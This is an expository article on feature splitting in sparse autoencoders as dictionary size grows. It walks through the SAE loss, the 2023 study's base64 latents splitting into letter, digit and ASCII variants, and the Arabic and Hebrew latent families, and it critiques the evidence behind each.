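# Early observations of feature splitting as sparse autoencoder dictionaries grow

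## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary size and what counts as splitting

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct each snapshot of a larger network's internal activity by adding up a few directions, called latents, from a dictionary. The person training it chooses the number of latents. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained increasingly large dictionaries on one small language model, single broad latents split into groups of narrower ones. For example, one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, became three and then many more. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) called this feature splitting, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported it again in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Researchers have since disagreed about whether larger dictionaries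 pick up finer distinctions that the model already makes or whether the SAE's training objective creates them.

The early reports use "feature" both for an SAE's latent and for a property that the model itself represents. The two need separate names because a latent may not correspond to any such property.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that successive layers transform. The numbers at a given point in the network are called its activations at that point. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons each output one number. The 2023 model has 512 MLP neurons, so its MLP activations for each token form a vector of 512 numbers.

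Such a vector is hard to study one neuron at a time because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to apparently unrelated things. One neuron in the 2023 model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space (a particular mixture of neurons) and letting these directions overlap. In 512 dimensions, at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. Any further direction overlaps with some of the others, so a reading of one feature also picks up a little of the features it overlaps with. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call this interference in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and their smallest example shows why it can be tolerable when features are sparse,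 meaning that few are present at once. In the example, two features share a single number line, one pointing in the positive direction and the other in the negative. If each is rarely present, they almost never occur together, and a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately can recover both with an error that vanishes as the features get rarer. Every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

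A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that features at right angles also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss than a monosemantic one, without superposition. The neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

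Some researchers now dispute the premise that neurons make poor units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons account for nearly all of one model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test, which is as compact as the explanation SAEs give. Nick Cammarata argued in October 2026 that most individual neurons are understandable, and Anthropic researchers found the following month that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

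### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector and computes how strongly each latent fires. The decoder adds up the latents' directions in those proportions to rebuild the vector. For a layer with $n$ neurons and a dictionary of $m$ latents, Bricken and colleagues write:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

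$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ holds the $n$ activations at one token, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction. The vector $\mathbf{f}$ holds the $m$ latent activations. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no latent activation is negative and many are exactly zero. The encoder's weight matrix $W_e$ has one row per latent, and the decoder's weight matrix $W_d$ has one column per latent. Each column of $W_d$ is a latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The encoder bias $\mathbf{b}_e$ sets a threshold for each latent. The SAE subtracts the decoder bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ before encoding and adds it back at the end.

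Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise the average, over a great many activation vectors, of

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, $\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the latent activations, and the L1 coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily they are penalized relative to error. Decoder directions all have length one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note of their own very similar SAE that without this constraint, training could lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations to match.

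In a small example, a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder rows are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with encoder biases 0, 0 and −0.05. $\mathbf{b}_d$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

For the activation vector (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1 for the first latent, −6 + 4 = −2 for the second and 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.05 = 4.95 for the third. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the third latent fires. The decoder returns 4.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.97, 3.96). The squared error is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025, the penalty is 0.1 × 4.95 = 0.495, and the loss is 0.4975.

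Without the third latent, the best code after retraining the encoder has the other two latents firing at 2.95 and 3.95, with an error of 0.005, a penalty of 0.69 and a loss of 0.695. Both dictionaries describe the vector well, but the smaller one has a higher loss because it needs two active latents instead of one. An SAE with spare latents can therefore lower its loss by giving a common combination its own direction. The loss does not depend on whether the model treats that combination as a unit.

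The L1 penalty also has the side effect of shrinking every positive activation. An activation of exactly 5 would reconstruct (3, 4) perfectly, but 4.95 gives a lower loss. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2025) lists this shrinkage among the penalty's drawbacks. Its alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and fixes the number of active latents directly.

### What earlier work led researchers to expect

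Anthropic's researchers began the 2023 experiment with a picture of features drawn from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent more known features than the networks had dimensions. In that picture, interference between overlapping features pushes their directions apart, so the directions end up spaced roughly evenly rather than in clusters of near-identical ones. The 2022 paper did consider correlated features, and found that some collapse into a single broader one, but its features were correlated only in whether they were present. Bricken and colleagues came to suspect that the clusters they saw arose mainly because features pushed the model's output the same way, which the 2022 experiments had not covered.

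The SAE itself came largely from elsewhere. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) reasoned that if only a few features are active at any moment, they might be recovered by sparse coding, an older family of methods for representing data with few components. They considered a one-hidden-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty to be among the simplest and most scalable versions. Using artificial data whose true features they knew, they also found a way to test whether an SAE had succeeded. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023), a replication by Cunningham and Smith, describes the test, which involves training dictionaries of different sizes and finding the nearest neighbour in the larger dictionary for each vector in the smaller one. When the SAEs had converged on the correct directions, the nearest neighbour was consistently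 a close match.

By that standard, splitting looks like a problem. If a dictionary's entries keep splitting as it grows, then either the smaller dictionary had not found the right directions or there is no final set of directions to find. Bricken and colleagues interpreted splitting more favorably, as a change of resolution, but they also allowed that the question of the "correct number of features" may not be well-posed.

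### One transformer, several dictionaries

They studied a single-layer transformer, which they trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They then ran it on 40 million passages and saved the MLP activations at 250 tokens from each, for a total of 10 billion vectors. They trained each SAE on a little over 8 billion of these vectors, shuffled and without repeats.

In a one-layer model, anything a latent adds to the MLP's activity reaches the output almost linearly, so the researchers could calculate how much each active latent raises or lowers the model's score for every possible next token. These numbers are the latent's logit weights. SAE training doesn't use them, so they are useful for checking what a latent represents.

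In the name A/1/2357, "A" is the transformer, 1 is the SAE training run and 2357 is the latent. "B" is a twin transformer with a different random seed. Dictionary size increases from run A/0 to run A/5. A/0 has 512 latents, A/1 has 4,096, A/2 has 16,384 and A/5 has 131,072, or 256 for every neuron. All six runs use the same L1 coefficient, 0.004.

The A series uses a fixed L1 coefficient, which avoids a problem in earlier results. Cunningham and Smith traced odd diagonal patterns in those results to a step that divided the L1 term by dictionary size, so enlarging the dictionary also weakened the penalty. Even with a fixed coefficient, the number of latents that fire on a typical token can still change across the series.

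Larger dictionaries capture more of what the MLP layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the real MLP activations with A/1's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the predictive benefit it gets from the MLP. With the larger A/5, it kept 94.5%. In A/1, 168 latents were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. The researchers left both groups out of their analyses.

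A/0 is a somewhat questionable starting point because it has exactly as many latents as the layer has neurons. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the layer represents more features than that, so no SAE of A/0's size could give each feature its own latent, however well it was trained. Some of A/0's latents would have to be broad or leave things out. We would then expect something to change between A/0 and A/1, so a split there is weaker evidence than a split between A/1 and A/2 about what happens in a dictionary with more than enough latents.

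### Matching latents across dictionaries

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary, with decoder directions that lie close together, replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. The original latent is called the coarse latent, and the narrower ones are called its family. A latent for something that the smaller dictionary didn't represent at all is new coverage and doesn't count as a split.

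Bricken and colleagues inferred feature splitting by comparing dictionaries from separate training runs. No latent in A/1 descends from one in A/0, so they had to judge which latents in the two finished dictionaries correspond. These correspondences do not form a simple tree, because some latents both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next. The results depend heavily on how latents are matched, which the researchers did in three ways.

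One method was to compare decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Bricken and colleagues plotted all the decoder directions of A/0, A/1 and A/2 on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that places similar vectors near each other. Latents for base64, Arabic script and many other specific contexts formed tight clusters.

A latent's decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder determines when it fires, and the two vectors can differ. The base64 latents of A/1 have similar decoder directions, but their encoder rows are less similar, which helps the SAE distinguish the cases. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on a different one-layer model, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's own encoder and decoder vectors. Similarity between latents can also arise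 by chance. In one of Cunningham and Smith's comparisons, many latents had a best match in the other dictionary with a similarity of about 0.3, and random vectors produced a peak at the same value.

Latents can also be compared by their activations, for which Bricken and colleagues used a masked cosine similarity. They computed the cosine similarity of two latents' activations over only the tokens on which the first fires, then over only those on which the second fires, and kept the larger result. The mask is meant to detect narrow latents that fire on a subset of a broad latent's tokens. Suppose that a coarse latent fires on ten tokens and a narrow latent on two of those ten, all at equal strength. The similarity is 2/(√10 × √2), about 0.45, over the coarse latent's tokens and 1 over the narrow latent's tokens, so the score is 1.

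They drew a link between two latents when the score passed about 0.4, a threshold they picked to keep the graph small enough to look at while still showing some of the richness of the splitting. The threshold is lenient. If one latent fires on 100 tokens and another fires on just 16 of those, all at equal strength, the score is 16/(10 × 4) = 0.4. A latent that fires almost everywhere at a steady level will link to other latents that also fire often. Two latents that divide a subject between them without ever firing on the same token score zero, however closely related they are. A link in these graphs is a reason to look at a pair of latents, but it isn't enough to call the pair a split.

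The researchers also inspected examples manually, looking at the text on which a latent fires and the tokens it promotes. This way they found things they had missed using measures such as cosine similarity, including a family of latents for words starting with "P".

The best-known problem with judging latents by reading examples is that people often look only at the strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) gives a rough estimate, based on the published graph, that fewer than a tenth of the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet's "Golden Gate Bridge" latent are strong enough for the name to fit. Bricken and colleagues took this problem into account in their main test of readability, in which one of the team scored 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which was which, on samples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 out of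 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. But the test scored each one separately, and even if every latent in a supposed family is clear to a reader, that doesn't show whether together they cover what the coarse latent covered.

A readable latent may not reflect anything that the model learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. A language model gave the shuffled transformer's latents a higher median score for readability than those of A/1, largely because so many of them each fired on one particular token and were easy to describe. Aitchison (2025) and co-authors later found similar scores for trained and randomly initialised transformers across Pythia models of widely varying sizes. Logit weights better distinguished Bricken and colleagues' trained transformer from the shuffled one. Given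 a description of when a latent fires, a language model correctly identified which tokens the latent promotes 74% of the time for A/1, but did no better than the 50% expected by chance for the shuffled transformer.

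## Base64 text: one latent becomes three

Base64 represents any data with 64 ordinary characters, so that it can pass through systems built only for plain text. Email attachments, cryptographic keys and images inside web pages are often encoded this way. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the standard method. An encoder splits each set of three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits. Six bits can take 64 values, and each value has its own character. A to Z stand for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits 0 to 9 for 52 to 61, + for 62 and / for 63. If the last set has fewer than three bytes, the encoder pads it with zero bits and equals signs.

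For example, "foo" becomes Zm9v. The byte values of its letters are 102, 111 and 111, or 01100110, 01101111 and 01101111 in binary. Splitting these bits into groups of six gives 011001, 100110, 111101 and 101111. These are the numbers 25, 38, 61 and 47, which are written in Base64 as Z, m, 9 and v.

### One latent in A/0, three in A/1

A/0, the dictionary with 512 latents, has only one latent for base64, A/0/45, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. It also raises the model's scores for plausible next tokens such as Qg and zA, which would make it fire again.

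Bricken and colleagues did most of their analysis on A/1. The main base64 latent there, A/1/2357, skipped some tokens in the middle of base64 strings, including single digits such as 2, 4, 7 and 9. Two other latents, A/1/2364 and A/1/1544, also fired on parts of base64 strings, and all three promoted similar tokens, such as zf, mF and Gp. The researchers discuss this under the heading of features that "seemed like bugs", because three latents for a single context looked like duplication.

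They concluded that the three latents respond to different kinds of base64. A/1/2357 fires mostly on letters, A/1/2364 fires mostly on digits, and A/1/1544 fires on base64 that decodes to ordinary text in ASCII, the standard numbering of English letters, digits and punctuation. In their interpretation, A/1 covers the same text as A/0/45 in finer detail. They had not been looking for different kinds of base64, and they present the case as an example of the method finding something unexpected.

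"Towards Monosemanticity" says only that the three latents "seem to jointly cover" what A/0/45 covered. A direct measure would be the share of A/0/45's total activation that falls on tokens where at least one of the three fires. Without that measurement, there could be unnoticed gaps in their coverage.

A/0 is also so small that it may only have room for one broad base64 latent. The step from A/1 to A/2 would be more informative, but Bricken and colleagues say only that the number of base64 latents goes from three to "many more", without describing what the new ones respond to.

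### The letter latent

To test A/1/2357, Bricken and colleagues needed a way to label base64 automatically. They used a score that a computer can work out for any string $s$:

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{base64})}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability of getting the string by picking characters at random from the base64 alphabet. Each base64 character contributes a factor of 1/64, and any other character contributes a factor of $10^{-10}$. The denominator is the product of the overall frequencies of the string's tokens. Because a latent can respond to earlier tokens as well as the current one, the researchers calculated the score for strings of different lengths ending at the current token and kept the highest.

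The correlation between this score and the latent's activation was only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues think this is mostly because the score is too broad. The formula gives a token of two base64 characters a probability of 1/4,096 under the random-character assumption, so the token on its own scores above zero whenever it makes up less than one in 4,096 tokens of the data. Many strings that aren't base64 meet that condition, including hexadecimal, which writes numbers with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F. Hexadecimal has its own latent in both A/0 (A/0/119) and A/1 (A/1/3817), so it was already separate from base64 before the split.

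Breadth is probably only part of the explanation. A correlation also falls when a latent doesn't fire on text with a high score, and the letter latent doesn't fire on single digits in base64. By contrast, A/1 has just one latent for DNA sequences, whose correlation with a yes-or-no version of a similar score is 0.8. Recalculating the base64 correlation without hexadecimal strings, and then without single digits, would show how much each affects it.

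Other evidence for the letter latent is better. The researchers looked at random examples from every level of activation, not just the top, and found the latent quite specific to base64. Its logit weights also make sense, since they give the largest boost to a distinct group of tokens typical of base64 and a smaller one to tokens with other common uses. For example, fr is also an abbreviation for French, so boosting it strongly whenever the context looked slightly like base64 would often be a mistake.

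A/1/2357 also has a close counterpart, B/1/2165, in the twin transformer. Their activations have a correlation of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.72 for A/1's latents and their best matches in B/1. This makes it unlikely that the latent is an accident of one training run. The match is weaker evidence that the transformer itself makes the distinction, because the two transformers share an architecture, a dataset and a tokenizer, and the two SAEs share a training objective. If that objective produces the split, it should do so in both SAEs.

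The letter latent isn't a copy of a single neuron either. The neuron that matches it best, A/neurons/470, has a correlation of only 0.18 with it. That neuron responds to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of URLs, and the tokens it promotes most are things like filename endings.

Base64 units have also turned up in other models. Anthropic researchers had earlier found a base64 neuron in one-layer models with an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, includes one in Llama 3.1 8B with a machine-written label that describes long runs of base64 characters. The tokens with the highest logit weights for this latent, which include "Ign", "htmlentities" and "_direction", don't look much like base64, so the label describes when the latent fires better than it describes its effect on the model's output. A latent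 in Gemma 3 12B has two machine-written labels on Neuronpedia, one for "base64 encoding" and one for identifiers that mix letters and digits, such as hashes and transaction numbers. The labels differ in much the same way as the 2023 score and the letter latent, since many strings look like base64 but aren't.

All of this supports the idea that models distinguish base64 from other text, but A/0/45 was already evidence of that. The case for splitting A/0/45 depends on the digit and ASCII latents.

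### The digit latent

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it, explains A/1/2364. It uses byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining pairs of neighbouring symbols that often occur together, including pairs of digits. If a base64 string contains Bq89mp, the tokenizer splits that part into Bq, 89 and mp, never separating the 8 from the 9.

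When 8 appears as a token by itself, the next character can't be a digit, because the tokenizer would have joined the two. This holds even when the string is random, and a model can use it to make a better prediction.

In random base64, each of the 64 characters has a 1/64 probability of coming next. After a single-digit token, the next character cannot be a digit, so the probability of each of the remaining 54 characters rises to 1/54. A model that takes this into account lowers its loss on the next character by roughly ln(64/54), or 0.17 nats. The true figure will differ somewhat, since many tokens contain several characters and the tokenizer joins other pairs too. But the reduction applies after every single-digit token in base64 text.

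The logit weights fit this explanation of why the transformer would treat single digits in base64 differently. The digit latent and the letter latent promote largely the same tokens, except that the digit latent has much lower weights for digits. SAE training doesn't use logit weights, so this difference is independent evidence for the explanation and makes the digit latent the best-supported part of the split.

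The shared predictions may also explain why the two latents have similar decoder directions. This would fit Bricken and colleagues' view of why latents cluster.

The split also changes the loop in A/0, where A/0/45 promotes tokens that make it fire again. In A/1, a token that activates the digit latent cannot be followed by another digit. The next token usually activates the letter latent, which gives digits some weight, so the digit latent may fire again later. The single self-sustaining latent has thus become a system with at least two states. Bricken and colleagues expected this sort of complication in larger dictionaries, though they don't work out the details for base64.

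However, the tokenizer's rule applies to all text, so a single-digit token in a date or a price can't have a digit token after it either. The transformer could therefore represent "this is base64" and "this token is a single digit" separately, and get the same prediction by adding up their effects. Even then, the sparsity penalty would favor giving the combination its own latent in an SAE trained on that transformer, because one active latent usually incurs a smaller penalty than two. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved for an idealized case that an extra direction can lower the L1-penalized loss even when the existing directions can already reconstruct everything.

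One could test this by comparing MLP activity on single digits in base64, single digits in ordinary text, and other base64 tokens. If the activity on digits in base64 is roughly the usual base64 activity plus the usual response to a digit, the split comes from the SAE. A substantial remainder would mean that the transformer itself represents the combination separately.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, give some reason to take the simpler possibility seriously. They found that many latents in one public set of SAEs mostly track simple statistics of the input. They suspect the cause is imbalance in the training data combined with a lack of complex error signals. To fix this, they add a separate term for each token, so that the latents no longer have to account for which token is present. Such an SAE, trained on the 2023 transformer, might not need a digit latent for base64.

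### The ASCII latent

Bricken and colleagues could find no obvious rule for when A/1/1544 fired. The clue was a token that it responded to particularly strongly, ICAgICAg. The token is the same four characters twice over, and the standard alphabet gives their values:

| Character | I | C | A | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 8 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| Six bits | 001000 | 000010 | 000000 | 100000 |

Joined together, the bits are 001000000010000000100000. Splitting them into groups of eight gives 00100000 three times. This is the binary form of 32, the ASCII code for a space, so ICAg encodes three spaces and ICAgICAg encodes six. Runs of spaces are common in computer code because programmers use them to indent lines.

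The researchers then decoded the examples on which each of the three latents fired most strongly. Base64 decodes in groups of four characters, and an excerpt can begin in the middle of a group. Starting one character late in ICAgICAg gives CAgI, which decodes to three backspace characters. Starting two late gives AgIC, three copies of another control code, and starting three late gives gICA, three bytes that aren't ASCII at all. Only starting at the beginning of a group produces anything printable. For each example, the researchers therefore chose the substring that decoded to the most printable ASCII characters.

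The top examples for A/1/1544 contained substrings that decoded to ASCII text. None of the top examples for A/1/2357 or A/1/2364 did.

Choosing the best substring makes it easier to succeed by chance. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable ASCII characters, so a group of four base64 characters from random data decodes to three printable characters about 5% of the time. An excerpt contains several groups and has four possible starting points, so one printable group would be weak evidence. The chance of four in a row is about seven in a million for a given starting point. The same procedure failed on the examples for the other two latents, which serve as a control. The top examples for A/1/1544 therefore very likely encode text.

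This could also plausibly help the transformer's predictions. Every ASCII code begins with a zero when written as eight bits, so in base64 that encodes ASCII, the first character of each group of four must be a capital letter or one of a to f. Zeros at fixed places also rule out half the alphabet for the second and third characters. Josefsson warns that base encoding gives data a "characteristic probability distribution" that can help codebreakers, and a language model could use the same regularity. If a model kept track of its position in each group, ruling out half of the characters would lower the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69, at three characters out of every four, which is four times the reduction from a single digit. However, tokens don't line up with groups of four, so a one-layer model may achieve only a small part of this.

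It's also possible that A/1/1544 simply responds to familiar tokens, including ICAgICAg, that happen to come from encoded text. It would then fire on the most common kinds of encoded text and miss the rest, and top examples alone can't rule this out.

People are good at finding patterns in top examples, including patterns that mean little. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and others in which annotators looked at the sentences that scored highest along various directions in the activations of BERT, an earlier language model. The annotators found patterns for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. Decoding base64 is a stricter test than an annotator's impression, and Bricken and colleagues had the other two latents for comparison. But they found the rule by looking at strong activations and then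 reported the decoding test only on strong activations.

The missing test is to encode ordinary prose, computer code and random bytes in base64, run all of them through the transformer, and record how often A/1/1544 fires on each at every activation strength. The same text should also appear at different positions relative to base64's four-character groups, because this changes the encoding. On its own, "foo" becomes Zm9v, but with a space in front it becomes IGZvbw==. Given enough context, a latent for encoded text in general should respond to both, while a latent for familiar tokens could easily miss one.

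A further check would be to zero A/1/1544 and measure how much worse the transformer's predictions get on encoded text and on encoded random data. If the latent has a role of its own, predictions should worsen more on encoded text. Bricken and colleagues had already zeroed each of A/1's latents in turn and recorded the effect on individual tokens, so they had the tools for this. They also compared the logit weights of the letter and digit latents, and the same comparison for the ASCII latent would show whether it promotes the characters that encoded text makes more likely. Shi and colleagues want a similar causal test for a split in GPT-2, where they know of no study showing that the narrower latents have distinct roles.

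### Later references to the split

Nobody seems to have published a re-test of the three latents. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a doctoral dissertation by the 2023 paper's lead author, includes the work as a chapter. Its figure captions give the same account of the three latents as the 2023 paper.

*Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting*, a write-up of a project on splitting latents, picks one latent as a good candidate for splitting because it resembles the base64 latent of 2023. The chosen latent fires on the hyphen in words beginning with "multi-" and much less on hyphens in phrases such as "long-standing" and "3-point landing". The comparison assumes the earlier result is correct, including the ASCII latent, for which the published evidence is still a set of top examples.

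## Arabic, Hebrew and other language latents

Arabic and Hebrew are easier to label automatically than base64, which shares its characters with ordinary text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps each script's letters in their own blocks, so a program can recognise them. Bricken and colleagues used this to study a group of at least four Arabic latents in A/1 and a pair of Hebrew ones.

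### The Arabic latents

The main Arabic latent, A/1/3450, fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which all use the Arabic script. That script makes up 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, about 620 times its share of the data. The script's share is higher when the latent fires more strongly, going from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for activations above 5.

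To label the text, the researchers used the same kind of score as for base64, but got the numerator from Bayes' rule. The overall probability of the string then cancels out:

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic})}{P(s)}=\log\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

They set $P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)$ to 1 if every character in the string belongs to an Arabic block, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. If $P(\text{Arabic})$ is 0.0013, the score is about 6.6 in the first case and −16.4 in the second, so it works almost like a yes-or-no test. Spaces and punctuation count as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence, so the 81% may understate how specific the latent is.

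Over 40 million tokens, the activation of A/1/3450 has a correlation of 0.74 with the yes-or-no version of this score. The equivalent correlation for the base64 letter latent was only 0.38. The correlation for A/1/3450 is below 1 partly because it does not fire on some Arabic tokens, and a different latent fires on many of those.

One such token is the prefix ال ("al-"), the Arabic equivalent of "the". In a random sample of text, A/1/3450 failed to fire on it five times, and A/1/3134 fired in exactly those five places. This resembles absorption, in which a general latent stops firing where a more specific one fires instead.

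Another gap arises because the tokenizer often splits an Arabic character into two tokens. UTF-8, the usual encoding for Unicode text, stores the letter ث as two bytes, D8 and AB in hexadecimal, and the tokenizer can turn each byte into a separate token. A/1/3399 fires on the first of these tokens, and A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last.

This division makes sense given which tokens can come next. D8 and D9 are the first bytes of most Arabic letters and are among the tokens that A/1/3450 promotes most. But the byte after a D8 has to complete the character, which neither D8 nor D9 can do. If A/1/3450 also fired on first bytes, it would promote tokens that cannot follow. As with single digits in base64, the tokenizer creates a position where the model has to predict something different.

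There is good evidence that the transformer uses A/1/3450. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts share. When the researchers fixed the latent at its maximum value after a list of numbers, the model generated text that fit their interpretation. They describe neither test for A/1/3134 or A/1/3399, so the only evidence for their interpretation of those two latents is when they fire. They also list a fourth latent, A/1/1466, without giving its role.

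The twin transformer has a latent, B/1/1334, that closely matches the main one, with an activation correlation of 0.91. Their logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23. Both latents strongly promote Arabic tokens, but most of the vocabulary isn't Arabic, and the small weights on the other tokens look like noise that differs between the transformers.

No single neuron does the same job as A/1/3450. The neuron whose activity best matches it, A/neurons/489, responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a small fraction of what activates it. Bricken and colleagues point out that languages are natural candidates for superposition because they rarely appear together. A model can therefore use the same neurons for several languages with little risk of confusion.

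### The Hebrew pair

The main Hebrew latent, A/1/416, has a correlation of 0.55 with a Hebrew version of the score. Its best-matching neuron is again A/neurons/489, with a correlation of 0.1, and its counterpart in B/1 has a correlation of 0.92.

In UTF-8, every Hebrew letter begins with the byte D7. A second latent, A/1/1016, fires on that byte and promotes the bytes that can complete a Hebrew character. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the tokens that A/1/416 misses. The Hebrew case also supports the explanation of the Arabic pair, because for Hebrew they report which bytes the first-byte latent promotes as well as when it fires.

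The known divisions follow grammar, in the case of "al-", and bytes. Bricken and colleagues report no separate latent for Farsi, Urdu or any dialect of Arabic, but some of these latents could still fire more often on one language. Farsi and Urdu use the article "al-" mainly in phrases borrowed from Arabic, so A/1/3134 probably fires more often on Arabic. Farsi also has letters that standard Arabic lacks, such as گ, whose first byte is DA. Running each latent on equal amounts of text in the three languages would show how much its firing rate differs between them.

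### A cluster with no known parent

The 2023 report counts the base64 latents at each dictionary size but not the Arabic ones, and it names no Arabic latent in A/0. It therefore documents no coarse latent that the Arabic family could have replaced.

The report includes a UMAP plot of decoder directions from A/0, A/1 and A/2, where the Arabic latents form one of the tight clusters. But the plot doesn't show how the cluster arose. A/0 might have had one Arabic latent that split, or a broader latent for several foreign scripts, much like A/neurons/489. It might also have had nothing for Arabic, in which case the larger dictionaries added these latents without any split. All three cases could produce the same cluster, because latents that promote the same tokens tend to have similar directions whatever their origin.

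A/0 does have latents for individual languages, including German (A/0/493) and French (A/0/14). Bricken and colleagues mention these because other researchers had found similar ones in other models, and they don't trace them into the larger dictionaries. Even a dictionary of 512 latents can therefore include one for a single language, though German and French are probably more common than Arabic in the Pile.

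The division by bytes may also already be present in A/0. In a discussion that draws mostly on that dictionary, the report describes a pair of latents for Tamil, whose characters the tokenizer usually splits into two tokens. One latent fires on the first token and promotes the second, and the other does the reverse. Chinese has a similar pair. One latent fires only on the first token of a split character. The other fires on the second token and on the many common characters that have their own tokens, since a new character can follow either.

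If the smallest dictionary already separates the two parts of a Tamil character, A/1/3450 and A/1/3399 may never have been one latent. The "al-" latent would then be the best candidate for a real split in the Arabic family.

### Families in larger models

Researchers have since looked for language latents in much larger, multilingual models. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran the same sentences in ten languages, including Arabic, through two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each latent by its average activation in one language minus its average in the other nine. For most languages, one latent scored far higher than the rest, and a few languages had a second latent that also scored high.

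They then removed the top two latents for a language from the model's activations. For a latent with unit direction $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$, this means replacing each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{d}}\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

Removing a language's latents raised the model's loss much more on text in that language than on other text. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing both French latents raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. For Spanish and Japanese text, the effects were roughly additive. Each French latent may partly make up for the loss of the other, which would mean they have related functions. However, in six layers the second French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish, so it can't be specific to French in those layers.

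The score Deng and colleagues used favours broad latents. A latent that fires at a strength of 10 on 80% of tokens has an average activation of 8, while one that fires just as strongly on 5% of tokens has an average of 0.5. A latent like A/1/3134 would therefore rank low however specific it was to Arabic, so finding one dominant latent per language doesn't rule out narrower ones for the same language.

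Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, used a test that a narrow latent is more likely to pass. They kept the latents that fired at least once in each of 100 sentences in a language, then discarded any that also fired in every sequence of random tokens. A latent for a very common article could pass, since it needs to fire only once per sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, this typically left fewer than five latents per language, and again one was dominant. Removing the top two in each layer raised the loss only for that language. A group of that size would be similar to the four Arabic latents of A/1, though Arabic wasn't among the five languages analyzed.

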